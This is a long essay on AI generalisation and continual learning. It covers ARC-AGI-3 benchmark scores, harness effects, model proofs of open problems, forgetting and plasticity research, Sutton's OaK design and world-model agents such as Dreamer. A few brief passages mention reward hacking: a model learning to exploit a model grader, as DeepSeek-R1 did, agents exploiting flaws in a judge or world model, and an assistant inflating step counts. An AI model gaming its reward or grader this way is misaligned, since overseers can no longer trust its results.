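For the third version of its benchmark, ARC Prize set up a small game studio and built 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

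The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, which removes much of the knowledge that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. As a rule of thumb, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Only 25 games are public, and the other 110 are harder and intentionally unlike them.

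The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the model took, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap of 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, testers stop a run at five times the baseline to save money. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game makes up a third of the total. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

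When ARC Prize released the first previews, its baseline was the second-best human tester on each level. But in one game, an early choice that players could not yet understand determined whether the shortest solution was still possible, so a single lucky tester could set the baseline. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline is now the median tester on each level, and ARC Prize raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115% so that one weak level wouldn't pull down the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

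A score of 100% is still better than most people would get, because the median includes only testers who finished the level, and many didn't. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. In its published records, 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%) ended in a complete solution. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 out of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

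### Why the first models failed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two newer models scored lower, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and explains their mistakes using 160 recorded runs.

Most often, the two models noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never worked out that it should use them together. Both models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Breakout and Frogger, and wasted moves testing rules from the wrong game. Sometimes a model won a level while misunderstanding its rules. The first level of one game was forgiving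 enough that Opus 4.7 finished it in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but the model kept its mistaken theory until the run ended.

These failures look much like what Sutskever described and what Karpathy worried about, that models rely on what they remember. But the way ARC Prize ran the test made them worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI found two reasons for the low score. The testing software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

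GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised the older history instead of deleting it. The model was unchanged, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Its score was still below the estimated 48% for the average tester, so forgetting explains a large part of the early failures but not all of them.

In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, described software that made models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The system used Claude Opus 4.8, with the stronger Fable 5 for games that went badly, and scored 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights. It kept the better result for each game played twice, which raises the score somewhat.

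The more serious problem is that people had supplied the method. ARC Prize had found that such software can work extremely well on one game and not help at all on another. A system from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model scored 0% on a second game with or without the system. In the summer of 2026, models could evidently investigate a game scientifically when someone had laid out the steps, but they rarely worked out the steps themselves.

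### Fewer moves than people

The next generation needed much less help. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a private set of 55 games in the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% when the software also kept its reasoning from move to move, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table adds later models, using ARC Prize's results and figures from its December announcement that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

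| Model, all in 2026 | Standard set-up | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so letting the model keep its reasoning between moves makes the comparison with people fairer. ARC Prize defends its standard set-up on the grounds that it treats every company's model the same way, and that a truly general system should manage under those conditions too. Keeping the reasoning seems to matter more than how much the model reasons. When its reasoning was kept, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including the lowest. In the standard set-up, its scores ranged from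 17.5% to 62.7%.

The number of actions a model takes is the most relevant measure of how efficiently it adapts. With its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected even models that could finish the games to remain inefficient, because it thought they would need much more exploration than people. Instead, once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

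In these runs, Astra described each game in a private shorthand that recorded where things were, what each control did and which steps came next. One plan was to extend one mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first again. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a small library of programs for a maze with guards. It started with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and for patrols that moved, and used another to compare its predictions with what it saw.

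This result bears on Sutton's claim that predicting text produces a model only of people, because nobody had said anything about these private games. Astra had to learn what its actions did and predict what further actions would do, which is what Sutton means by a world model. It also had to work out the goal. Sutton's reply about mathematics, that the system only works out the consequences of given assumptions, doesn't apply because the game gives no assumptions. He could still object that what Astra learned didn't change its weights.

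### How much the games can show

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people. Testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for saving moves, and the staff asked them to finish after about 20 minutes. People in that position will often press a key just to see what happens, because that is quicker than thinking. Thinking doesn't lower a model's score, so some of Astra's lead probably comes from thinking more and experimenting less. Even so, Astra's adaptation efficiency on these games was higher than the testers'.

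The games are also simple in ways that suit a language model. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, each level has a definite end, and everything that matters can be written as a short list of rules. By contrast, a new employee learning which colleagues to trust gets noisy evidence slowly, with no clear signal that she has finished. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't call Astra a general intelligence.

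The effect of practice on similar games is harder to judge. Developers had the 25 public games for months before GPT-6 came out and could have generated thousands more. ARC Prize tests models through the ordinary service that customers use, which excludes systems built only for the test, but it can't inspect what a company trained on. The private games use different mechanics, which limits how much such practice would help. Many human testers had presumably played video games as well. If a model has practised on thousands of games and can then pick up a new one in fewer moves than a person, it has learned how to learn games, but we don't yet know whether that ability carries over to anything else.

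ARC Prize's results give some reason to doubt that current models' reasoning skills transfer to unfamiliar kinds of problems. Several smaller models do very well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but can hardly play the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8% on the three tests, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.6%. The puzzles and games are supposed to draw on the same basic concepts, so if these models had learned to reason with those concepts in general, one would expect more of the skill to carry over. However, the games also require a long memory and a willingness to explore, which the puzzles don't.

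Cost matters less for this comparison because it reflects a difference in computing, not data. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus bonuses. This gap is shrinking. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 contest entry that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using an open model on a single graphics card with no internet access. The entry tested hypotheses about a game in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts.

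The best systems are no longer "dramatically worse than people" at the kind of problem these games contain. Sutskever's remark was about the models of 2025, and the early results support him. The 99.9% result doesn't settle whether the best systems now generalise as well as people across ordinary work, where tasks rarely have fixed rules and a clear finish.

### New theorems

Unlike puzzles, open problems in mathematics rule out retrieval as an explanation for a model's success. If nobody has ever proved a conjecture, the training data contained no proof to retrieve.

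GPT-5.6 Sol's solution of the cycle double cover conjecture is an early example. The conjecture says that in any network where every link lies on a loop, some set of loops together uses each link exactly twice. More famous results followed. Faisal recounts that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and describes how far the prime numbers deviate from their average spacing. OpenAI also produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force.

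These proofs refute the idea that systems built on pre-training can only repeat what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence about how such systems handle unfamiliar kinds of problem. A conjecture can be unsolved even though its definitions, related theorems and the standard methods of its field fill thousands of pages of text, and the model starts with all of that knowledge. A player of an ARC game knows almost nothing about it at the beginning, but the solution is usually short. GPT-5.6 Sol was good at open conjectures and poor at ARC games in the same month, so a single scale can't capture how unlike the training data a problem is.

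Mathematics also lets a system check whether it is right. It can try an argument, find the faulty step and try again, thousands of times if necessary. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field when the base model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers. Proofs meet both conditions unusually well, as does most programming. The recent proofs went beyond what the paper predicted in the spring of 2026, when it said that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation were well out of reach. But they fit its two conditions, and they don't show what happens where those conditions fail.

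The same paper contrasts this with people, whose ability to reason it says isn't limited by what they know about a field. That seems too generous to people. A good lawyer who has never studied chemistry will reason badly about why a reaction failed, and she will need to learn some chemistry before she improves. People probably differ from current systems in how much they need to learn, and in whether somebody has to prepare the material for them.

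Much ordinary work can't be checked exactly. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks whether to drop a product that sells badly but brings in loyal customers. No program can grade the answer, the results take years, and the owner will never see how the other choice would have turned out. Developers can't easily use thousands of such problems for RL, and if another model grades the answers, the system may learn to exploit that model, as DeepSeek-R1 did. A system could therefore be far better than any mathematician at finding proofs and still give mediocre advice about the product.

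ARC Prize's organisers say that current systems can exhaustively work through an open problem once somebody has stated it formally. The next version of their test, which they hope to release in early 2027, is meant to measure whether a system can come up with new ideas of its own. Such a test will be difficult to design, because the more open-ended a task is, the harder it is to score without relying on somebody's opinion.

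### ARC without any reading

The results of GPT-6 Astra and the systems that produced the proofs can't show how much of their ability came from text, so it is useful to look at systems that were never exposed to text.

Several of these systems do surprisingly well on the older ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. In 2025 ARC Prize gave its top paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its answer. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times as much as GPT-4o, and about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another winner, CompressARC, has no pre-training and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It looks for the shortest description of the example grids, so it applies the compression idea without any text. It solved between 20% and 34% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

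In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched the Tiny Recursive Model with a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It still learned by next-token prediction, but from about 1,000 puzzles instead of trillions of words. Faisal reports that by the end of 2026, a network with 76 million weights and no pre-training had reached 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules using built-in ideas about shapes and objects. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of ordinary computing each.

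So pre-training on text isn't necessary for this kind of reasoning, and for years it was a very inefficient way to get it. These systems need a suitable prior and some training on the puzzles themselves. But they succeed only on a narrow range of problems. Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so the evaluation tests his network only on new combinations of familiar concepts. None of these systems can read a contract or fix a program, and a person would have to redesign one to adapt it to a different kind of task.

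On the interactive games, systems that weren't trained on text have done much worse so far. A small network that used RL to learn which actions would change the screen won a preview contest in August 2025 with 12.6%. Sutton might like its method, since it learned entirely from its own actions. But it got through levels largely by trying many combinations of moves, which the scoring formula penalizes. A year later, Frieder's entry, which started from a pre-trained language model, scored six times as much on a larger set of games. The two contests used different games and the later entry had far more computing power, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the value of pre-training. Frieder's result does show that a model that has read about experiments, maps and programs can use that knowledge in games that contain no words.

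To measure properly how much pre-training contributes, researchers would have to give identical RL and software to models pre-trained on different data, then test them all on the same unfamiliar games. Zhang, Neubig and Yue ran a similar experiment with small models and word problems, but outsiders know too little about the training of a model like GPT-6 Astra to repeat it at that scale.

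## Can a system learn from its own experience and keep learning?

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than the typical human tester, but playing doesn't change its weights. If it is given the same game a week later without its notes, it has to work everything out again. Developers could keep training a model after release, but they rarely do, because training on new material can damage what a network has already learned and make it worse at learning.

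### Why new lessons damage old ones

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on something new. A very simple predictor shows how it happens. Suppose the predictor multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. If its answer to a new example is off by $\delta$, training changes the weights in proportion to that example's input, and the answer to an old example then changes by

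$$\Delta y_{\text{old}} = \alpha\,\delta\,(x_{\text{new}} \cdot x_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, which sets how far the weights move, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two inputs and adding the products, which gives their overlap. The old answer stays the same if the examples have no inputs in common, but if they overlap, it changes whether or not what was learned from the new example applies to the old one. With a step size of 0.1, an error of 2 and an overlap of 3, the old answer changes by 0.6. Each small training step in a large network works in much the same way, except that the overlap is between gradients, the directions in which each example would change the weights.

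Pre-training avoids most of this damage by shuffling its text. If a sentence about football disturbs what the model knows about chemistry, another sentence about chemistry soon repairs it. A system learning from its own experience would get long stretches on one subject, without the regular reminders of others that repair the damage. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) note in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that when developers have a lot of new data, they usually discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time.

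Forgetting is less severe in large models than it was in the small networks of early research. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that developers already train language models in several different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. Wider networks forget less, partly because their gradients overlap less, and pre-trained models forget less than models that start from random weights. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) extends this last finding to models that control robots, but also cites evidence that pre-training doesn't eliminate forgetting. The effect of size is disputed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that forgetting got worse as language models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights, though this may simply be because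 the larger models had more to lose.

Some of the damage is in a small part of the model, the output embeddings. Each token in the vocabulary has its own output embedding, a list of numbers the model uses to score that token. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different groups of weights during further training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that seldom appeared in the new text. This makes sense because next-token prediction lowers the score of every token that didn't come next. In a long run of Korean text, French tokens never come next, so nothing raises their scores again.

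A small change to the optimiser prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, without making them worse at learning the new text. Combining it with replay, which mixes old text into the new, prevented 80% in one case. Repairing the embeddings after training undid less than 5% of the forgetting, so the protection has to happen during training. The method suits new data that uses only part of the vocabulary, and would probably help less with a new subject written in ordinary English.

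### Networks that wear out

A network can also lose plasticity, meaning it gets worse at learning new things. This is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, showed this with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They paired up its 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. A network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder on average, so the decline must have come from changes in the network.

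The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant learned to walk using PPO, a reinforcement learning method. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed every time. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar decline in agents that cycled through a series of Atari games.

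In the networks that had lost plasticity, many units (artificial neurons) had stopped responding to nearly all inputs, and the weights had grown. Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which trains the network as usual but keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random weights. This preserved plasticity throughout the tests. Shrinking all the weights towards zero also helped in many cases, but some popular techniques, including normalisation, made the loss of plasticity worse.

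These networks were much smaller than language models and had a different design. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran a closer test. They trained transformers on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how fast a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy.

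At first, practice with other languages made the larger models better at learning Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle in models with 5 and 12 million weights, and after the seventh in a model with 83 million. Larger models declined later, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before the decline. The models used layer normalisation and weight decay, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* credits with reducing the loss of plasticity, so these techniques don't fully prevent it.

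For the model with 83 million weights, seven cycles come to 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per weight. Even heavily trained commercial models usually get fewer tokens per weight, which may be why developers can still fine-tune them successfully. But a system meant to learn for decades would have no such limit on its training. The largest model in the study had only 314 million weights, so applying the trend to models thousands of times larger is risky.

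### Notes, long inputs and small updates

Animals have a partial solution to forgetting. According to one influential theory, the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, and the cortex then learns it gradually, mixed in with other memories. This has much the same effect as shuffling training text. As evidence, Dupoux and colleagues describe how, when a rat pauses, the cells that recorded its recent route become active again, in the same or reverse order and much faster than the first time. Similar replay happens during sleep, sometimes in new combinations. Human adults can also relearn basic skills. Javed told Sequoia Capital that some people lose their sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk, but can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

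Language models have several substitutes for this kind of lasting change. The simplest is a longer input. By Patel's figures, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token of input. A million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the weights. The results for the 200 million tokens that an adult has heard and read would take up 64 terabytes. Researchers are finding ways to compress these results, but a model can't fit a lifetime of experience into its input.

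A model can instead write notes and look them up later, much as people use diaries. This works well for some tasks, including the ARC-AGI-3 games. However, a note helps only if the model writes down the right thing, finds it again, and understands it.

The third approach is to move what a model has learned from its input into its weights. In context distillation, a copy of the model learns to give the same answers without a document that the original gives with it:

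$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the document, $x$ is a question, $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta$ are the new ones. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of token probabilities are. If $c$ is a company's style guide, the trained copy should follow the guide without seeing it. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented a faster version, in which a second network takes a document as input and directly produces a small set of extra weights for the model.

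Some products already update their models with data from users. Javed's example is the coding tool Cursor, which pools data from many people for each update. Updating on a single example could damage the model, and using a large batch avoids this. But a programmer can't teach Cursor's shared model her own habits this way, because her data is averaged with everyone else's.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that notes, retrieval and distillation may be enough if developers combine them, since the obstacle is often the cost of updating a model frequently or separately for each user. A more serious weakness, according to the essay, is that models gain little from earlier learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any mathematician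 but don't learn a new field as efficiently as one might expect.

### Can a model copy the process of learning?

Byrnes thinks imitation can't produce this kind of growth. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict each move an RL program makes while learning an Atari game over a million steps. The transformer may learn to play like the beginner or like the expert. But to keep learning as the program did once its own weights are fixed, it would have to reproduce, using only its internal activity, what the program achieved by changing its weights a million times. An ideal Solomonoff predictor could do this because it covers every possible program, including the one being copied, whereas a transformer can only find the closest match among the calculations it can carry out. In Byrnes's view, the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps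 is to run it.

Byrnes makes the same point about people with a thought experiment. A language model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its input. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that went beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first, and a network has a limited number of layers in which to build one idea on another. A student has the same problem on her first day, but after some weeks her brain has changed and the early chapters seem obvious, whereas the model still processes every new token with the weights it started with.

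One critic replied that the model can write notes as it works. The last layer's output becomes a token, which the first layer can use at the next step. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore perform up to a million layers of calculation in sequence. It might write an explanation of matrices that suits its own early layers, and RL could reward it for writing explanations that help later. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook text, which the model still has to understand with unchanged weights. Each written token also passes on little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000, although the model can also consult some of the calculations it made while reading earlier tokens.

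Several experiments seem to show transformers learning how to learn from records of reinforcement learning agents as they improved. Byrnes doubts this because the transformer may have seen the finished strategy in its training data and only reached it sooner than the agent did. He proposes cutting off the records before the agent gets good. If the transformer keeps improving past that point, it has copied the agent's learning process and not just its final strategy. A critic who had cited one of these studies as a counterexample conceded that the study's graph was not enough to tell which had happened.

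Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. ARC games are only weak evidence against his prediction, because a new game has a few rules, while linear algebra has hundreds of connected ideas. The recent proofs are also a poor test, since the models had already learned the basic concepts of those fields.

Moving knowledge into the weights is a better reply to Byrnes, but it doesn't refute his narrower claim. If a program collects a model's notes and trains the model on them, the program is doing the continual learning, as Byrnes says. He also expects that a group of language models training on their own output couldn't invent useful new concepts and absorb them. When another reader mentioned a system that had improved at mathematics in roughly this way, Byrnes replied that it relied on a proof checker to determine what was true, whereas human mathematicians made progress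 for centuries without one.

### Sutton's alternative

In 2025 Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, called for an "era of experience". They want agents that learn continuously from experience over years, act on the world through more than text, and get rewards from measurable results instead of human judgements of their answers. A fitness assistant, for example, might learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate. But an assistant rewarded for step counts might encourage extra steps that do little for the user's fitness, so Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback change which measurements count. According to Fortune (2026), Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, one of several new companies working on systems that learn continuously.

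Sutton's own design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches the door. Knowledge is what the agent expects to happen if it follows an option. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's summary of the design, lists five steps that the agent keeps repeating. A baby with a rattle illustrates them:

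1. The agent forms a new feature from what it already perceives, such as "the rattle is making a noise".
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature occur.
3. It learns an option that does so, such as grasping the rattle and shaking it.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the situation at the end and the reward along the way.
5. It uses the model to plan.

Options make long plans manageable. An agent that acts ten times a second takes 216,000 actions on a six-hour journey, far too many to plan one by one. With options such as "take a taxi to the airport" and "fly to Boston", it needs to predict only a few results. If $R(s,o)$ is the reward it expects while following option $o$ from situation $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,o)$ is the chance of ending up in situation $s'$, the value of being in $s$ is

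$$V(s) = \max_{o}\Big[R(s,o) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,o)\,V(s')\Big]$$

leaving out the discount for later rewards. The agent can also build new features from old ones, so its options could in principle become more and more abstract without a person defining them.

All of this depends on a network that can keep learning. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Besides adding fresh random units, as in continual backpropagation, he would give each weight its own step size. If most step sizes are tiny, a new example leaves most of the network alone. The agent has to learn the step sizes too, and Sutton published a rule for this in 1992, called IDBD. As *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets it out for the simple predictor described earlier, the rule is

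$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

where $w_i$ is a weight, $\alpha_i$ is its step size, $\theta$ controls how fast the step sizes change, and $h_i$ is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. If the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as before, the step size grows. If the pushes keep reversing, it shrinks.

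Suppose a weight starts at 0, its input is always 1, and the step size $\alpha_i$ and $\theta$ are both 0.1. The first correct answer is 1, so the weight rises to 0.1. If the next correct answer is also 1, the error is 0.9 and the step size grows by about 0.9%. If it is −1, the error is −1.1 and the step size shrinks by about 1.1%. Over thousands of examples, the predictor learns to ignore inputs that carry only noise.

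In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab with Javed. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that the lab's first research post introduced NetworkIDBD, a version of the rule for neural networks. In the lab's tests, the method learned the real pattern in noisy data, while ordinary training absorbed much of the noise. It learns from one moment at a time, without storing or replaying anything. The lab's goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed admits that just holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more power than that with present technology.

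The tests support one component of the design, but other parts are still missing. Sutton said in a lecture at MIT in May that he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK because the field still lacks reliable continual learning, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Researchers also need a good way to generate new features from old ones. Javed thinks the new methods could work for language models too, but only if developers train the models with them from the start, because the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge. He expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks makes the approach unattractive to companies with products to sell.

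### A controller for learning

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik object that engineers make all the decisions about how a model learns. In their design, System A learns from observation, System B learns from action, and System M controls which of them learns and from what.

Systems A and B help each other. System A learns a compact description of the world by watching and predicts what actions will do, so System B has far fewer possibilities to try. System A can also reward System B for finding things that System A predicts badly, which is a form of curiosity. System B chooses what System A observes. For example, a child who can't tell whether a box is empty can shake it.

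System M monitors a few simple signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty, tiredness or the sight of a face, rather than the sights and sounds themselves. It uses these signals to open or close connections between the other parts. When the agent is awake and confused, System M might make it explore or ask for help. During sleep, System M disconnects the senses and muscles and feeds stored memories to Systems A and B. Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M's rules should be fixed from birth, like a reflex. They argue that even learning from a teacher could come from fixed rules, such as paying attention when someone points.

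The parts depend on each other, so it is hard to know how to start any of them. Dupoux and colleagues would let a simulated evolution find the answer. If $\phi$ is an artificial genome, the aim is

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(A_0,\dots,A_K,\,B_0,\dots,B_K), \qquad (A_0,B_0,M)=\text{Init}(\phi)$$

The genome sets up all three systems at birth. Systems A and B then learn through $K$ updates under System M's control. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the agent did over its whole life. The outer search then changes the genome and repeats the process.

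This would take a huge amount of computation, because a whole life gives the outer search only one data point, and Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions. If a simulated childhood lasted five years and ran 1,000 times faster than real time, a million childhoods would take 5,000 years on one machine. Dupoux and colleagues have published a blueprint rather than a working system, and they think fully autonomous learning of this breadth is probably decades away. They also warn that the more freely a system explores and learns, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended goals.

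### Practising in imagination

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that no agent in the field had learned a model of the world and then planned with it. Javed immediately limited the claim to models built on abstractions the agent had discovered for itself. That qualification is necessary because several systems do learn a model and use it to choose or practise actions.

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, so it did not learn everything from its own experience. It used these rules to search possible continuations, then trained its network to prefer the moves the search had favoured. Its successor, MuZero, learned for itself how its moves would affect the game.

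The Dreamer systems, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, use a learned model for practice. DreamerV3 works roughly as follows:

1. The agent acts in a game and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. It trains a world model on these records. The model compresses each image into a short internal description and learns to predict the next description and the reward from the current description and an action.
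3. Starting from a remembered situation, the agent chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the agent chooses again. It continues for about 15 imagined steps.
4. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow after the imagined steps end. The agent makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic had expected.
5. The agent returns to the real game, where its new behaviour produces new records and exposes mistakes in the world model.

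Suppose an imagined sequence has three steps with rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the critic values the last situation at 5, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The sequence is worth

$$0 + 0.9\times 0 + 0.9^2\times 1 + 0.9^3\times 5 \approx 4.46$$

If the critic had expected 4, training makes the actions in the sequence more likely. The imagined sequences are short because the model's errors add up, as they can in a long written answer. An agent can also learn to exploit a mistake in its model, much as it can learn to exploit a flawed judge.

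This kind of practice has made RL far more economical with real experience. EfficientZero V2, which plans with a learned model in a similar way to MuZero, beat the human benchmark on Atari games after about two hours of play per game. The usual score is

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random player's score}}$$

and both its mean and its median over the games were above 1. The human benchmark comes from testers who had also practised for about two hours, and who already knew about things like ladders and keys. The network began with random weights. Trial and error therefore doesn't always take as much practice as it did for the RL program in Dubey and colleagues' platform game.

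But EfficientZero V2 trains a new network for each game, so after 25 games it learns the next one no faster, whereas a person would have picked up habits that carry over. Starting afresh also avoids the loss of plasticity that Abbas and colleagues found when one agent had to learn game after game. EfficientZero V2's results therefore show that it trains very efficiently on a narrow kind of task, but they provide little evidence about continual learning.

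Minecraft is a harder test, because a player has to gather wood, make tools and dig for a long time before finding a diamond. DreamerV3 found diamonds without any human examples, through its own play and imagined practice. Dreamer 4, from 2025, also found diamonds, but without playing the game during training. It learned its world model from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, copied the players, and then improved by RL inside the model. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts.

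Dreamer 4 supports Sutton's view that agents need a model of what their actions do. But it learned that model from recordings of people's actions, and it used imitation as a starting point for RL. Language models go through the same stages. The result is some evidence against his claim that imitation is the wrong place to begin. Byrnes would also object to counting only the recorded hours as experience, since he counts imagined practice too.

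None of these systems has shown general reasoning in language. AlphaZero can't explain a chess move, and a Dreamer agent that has learned to mine diamonds can't use a written guide to another game. Their success also depends on games in which an agent can make many attempts quickly and safely and the program supplies the reward. Sutton might reply that language is a late addition and that researchers should build the equivalent of a squirrel first. Even to meet that standard, an agent would have to get better at learning as it moved between unfamiliar tasks, while keeping its earlier skills. Oak Lab has not yet demonstrated such an agent.
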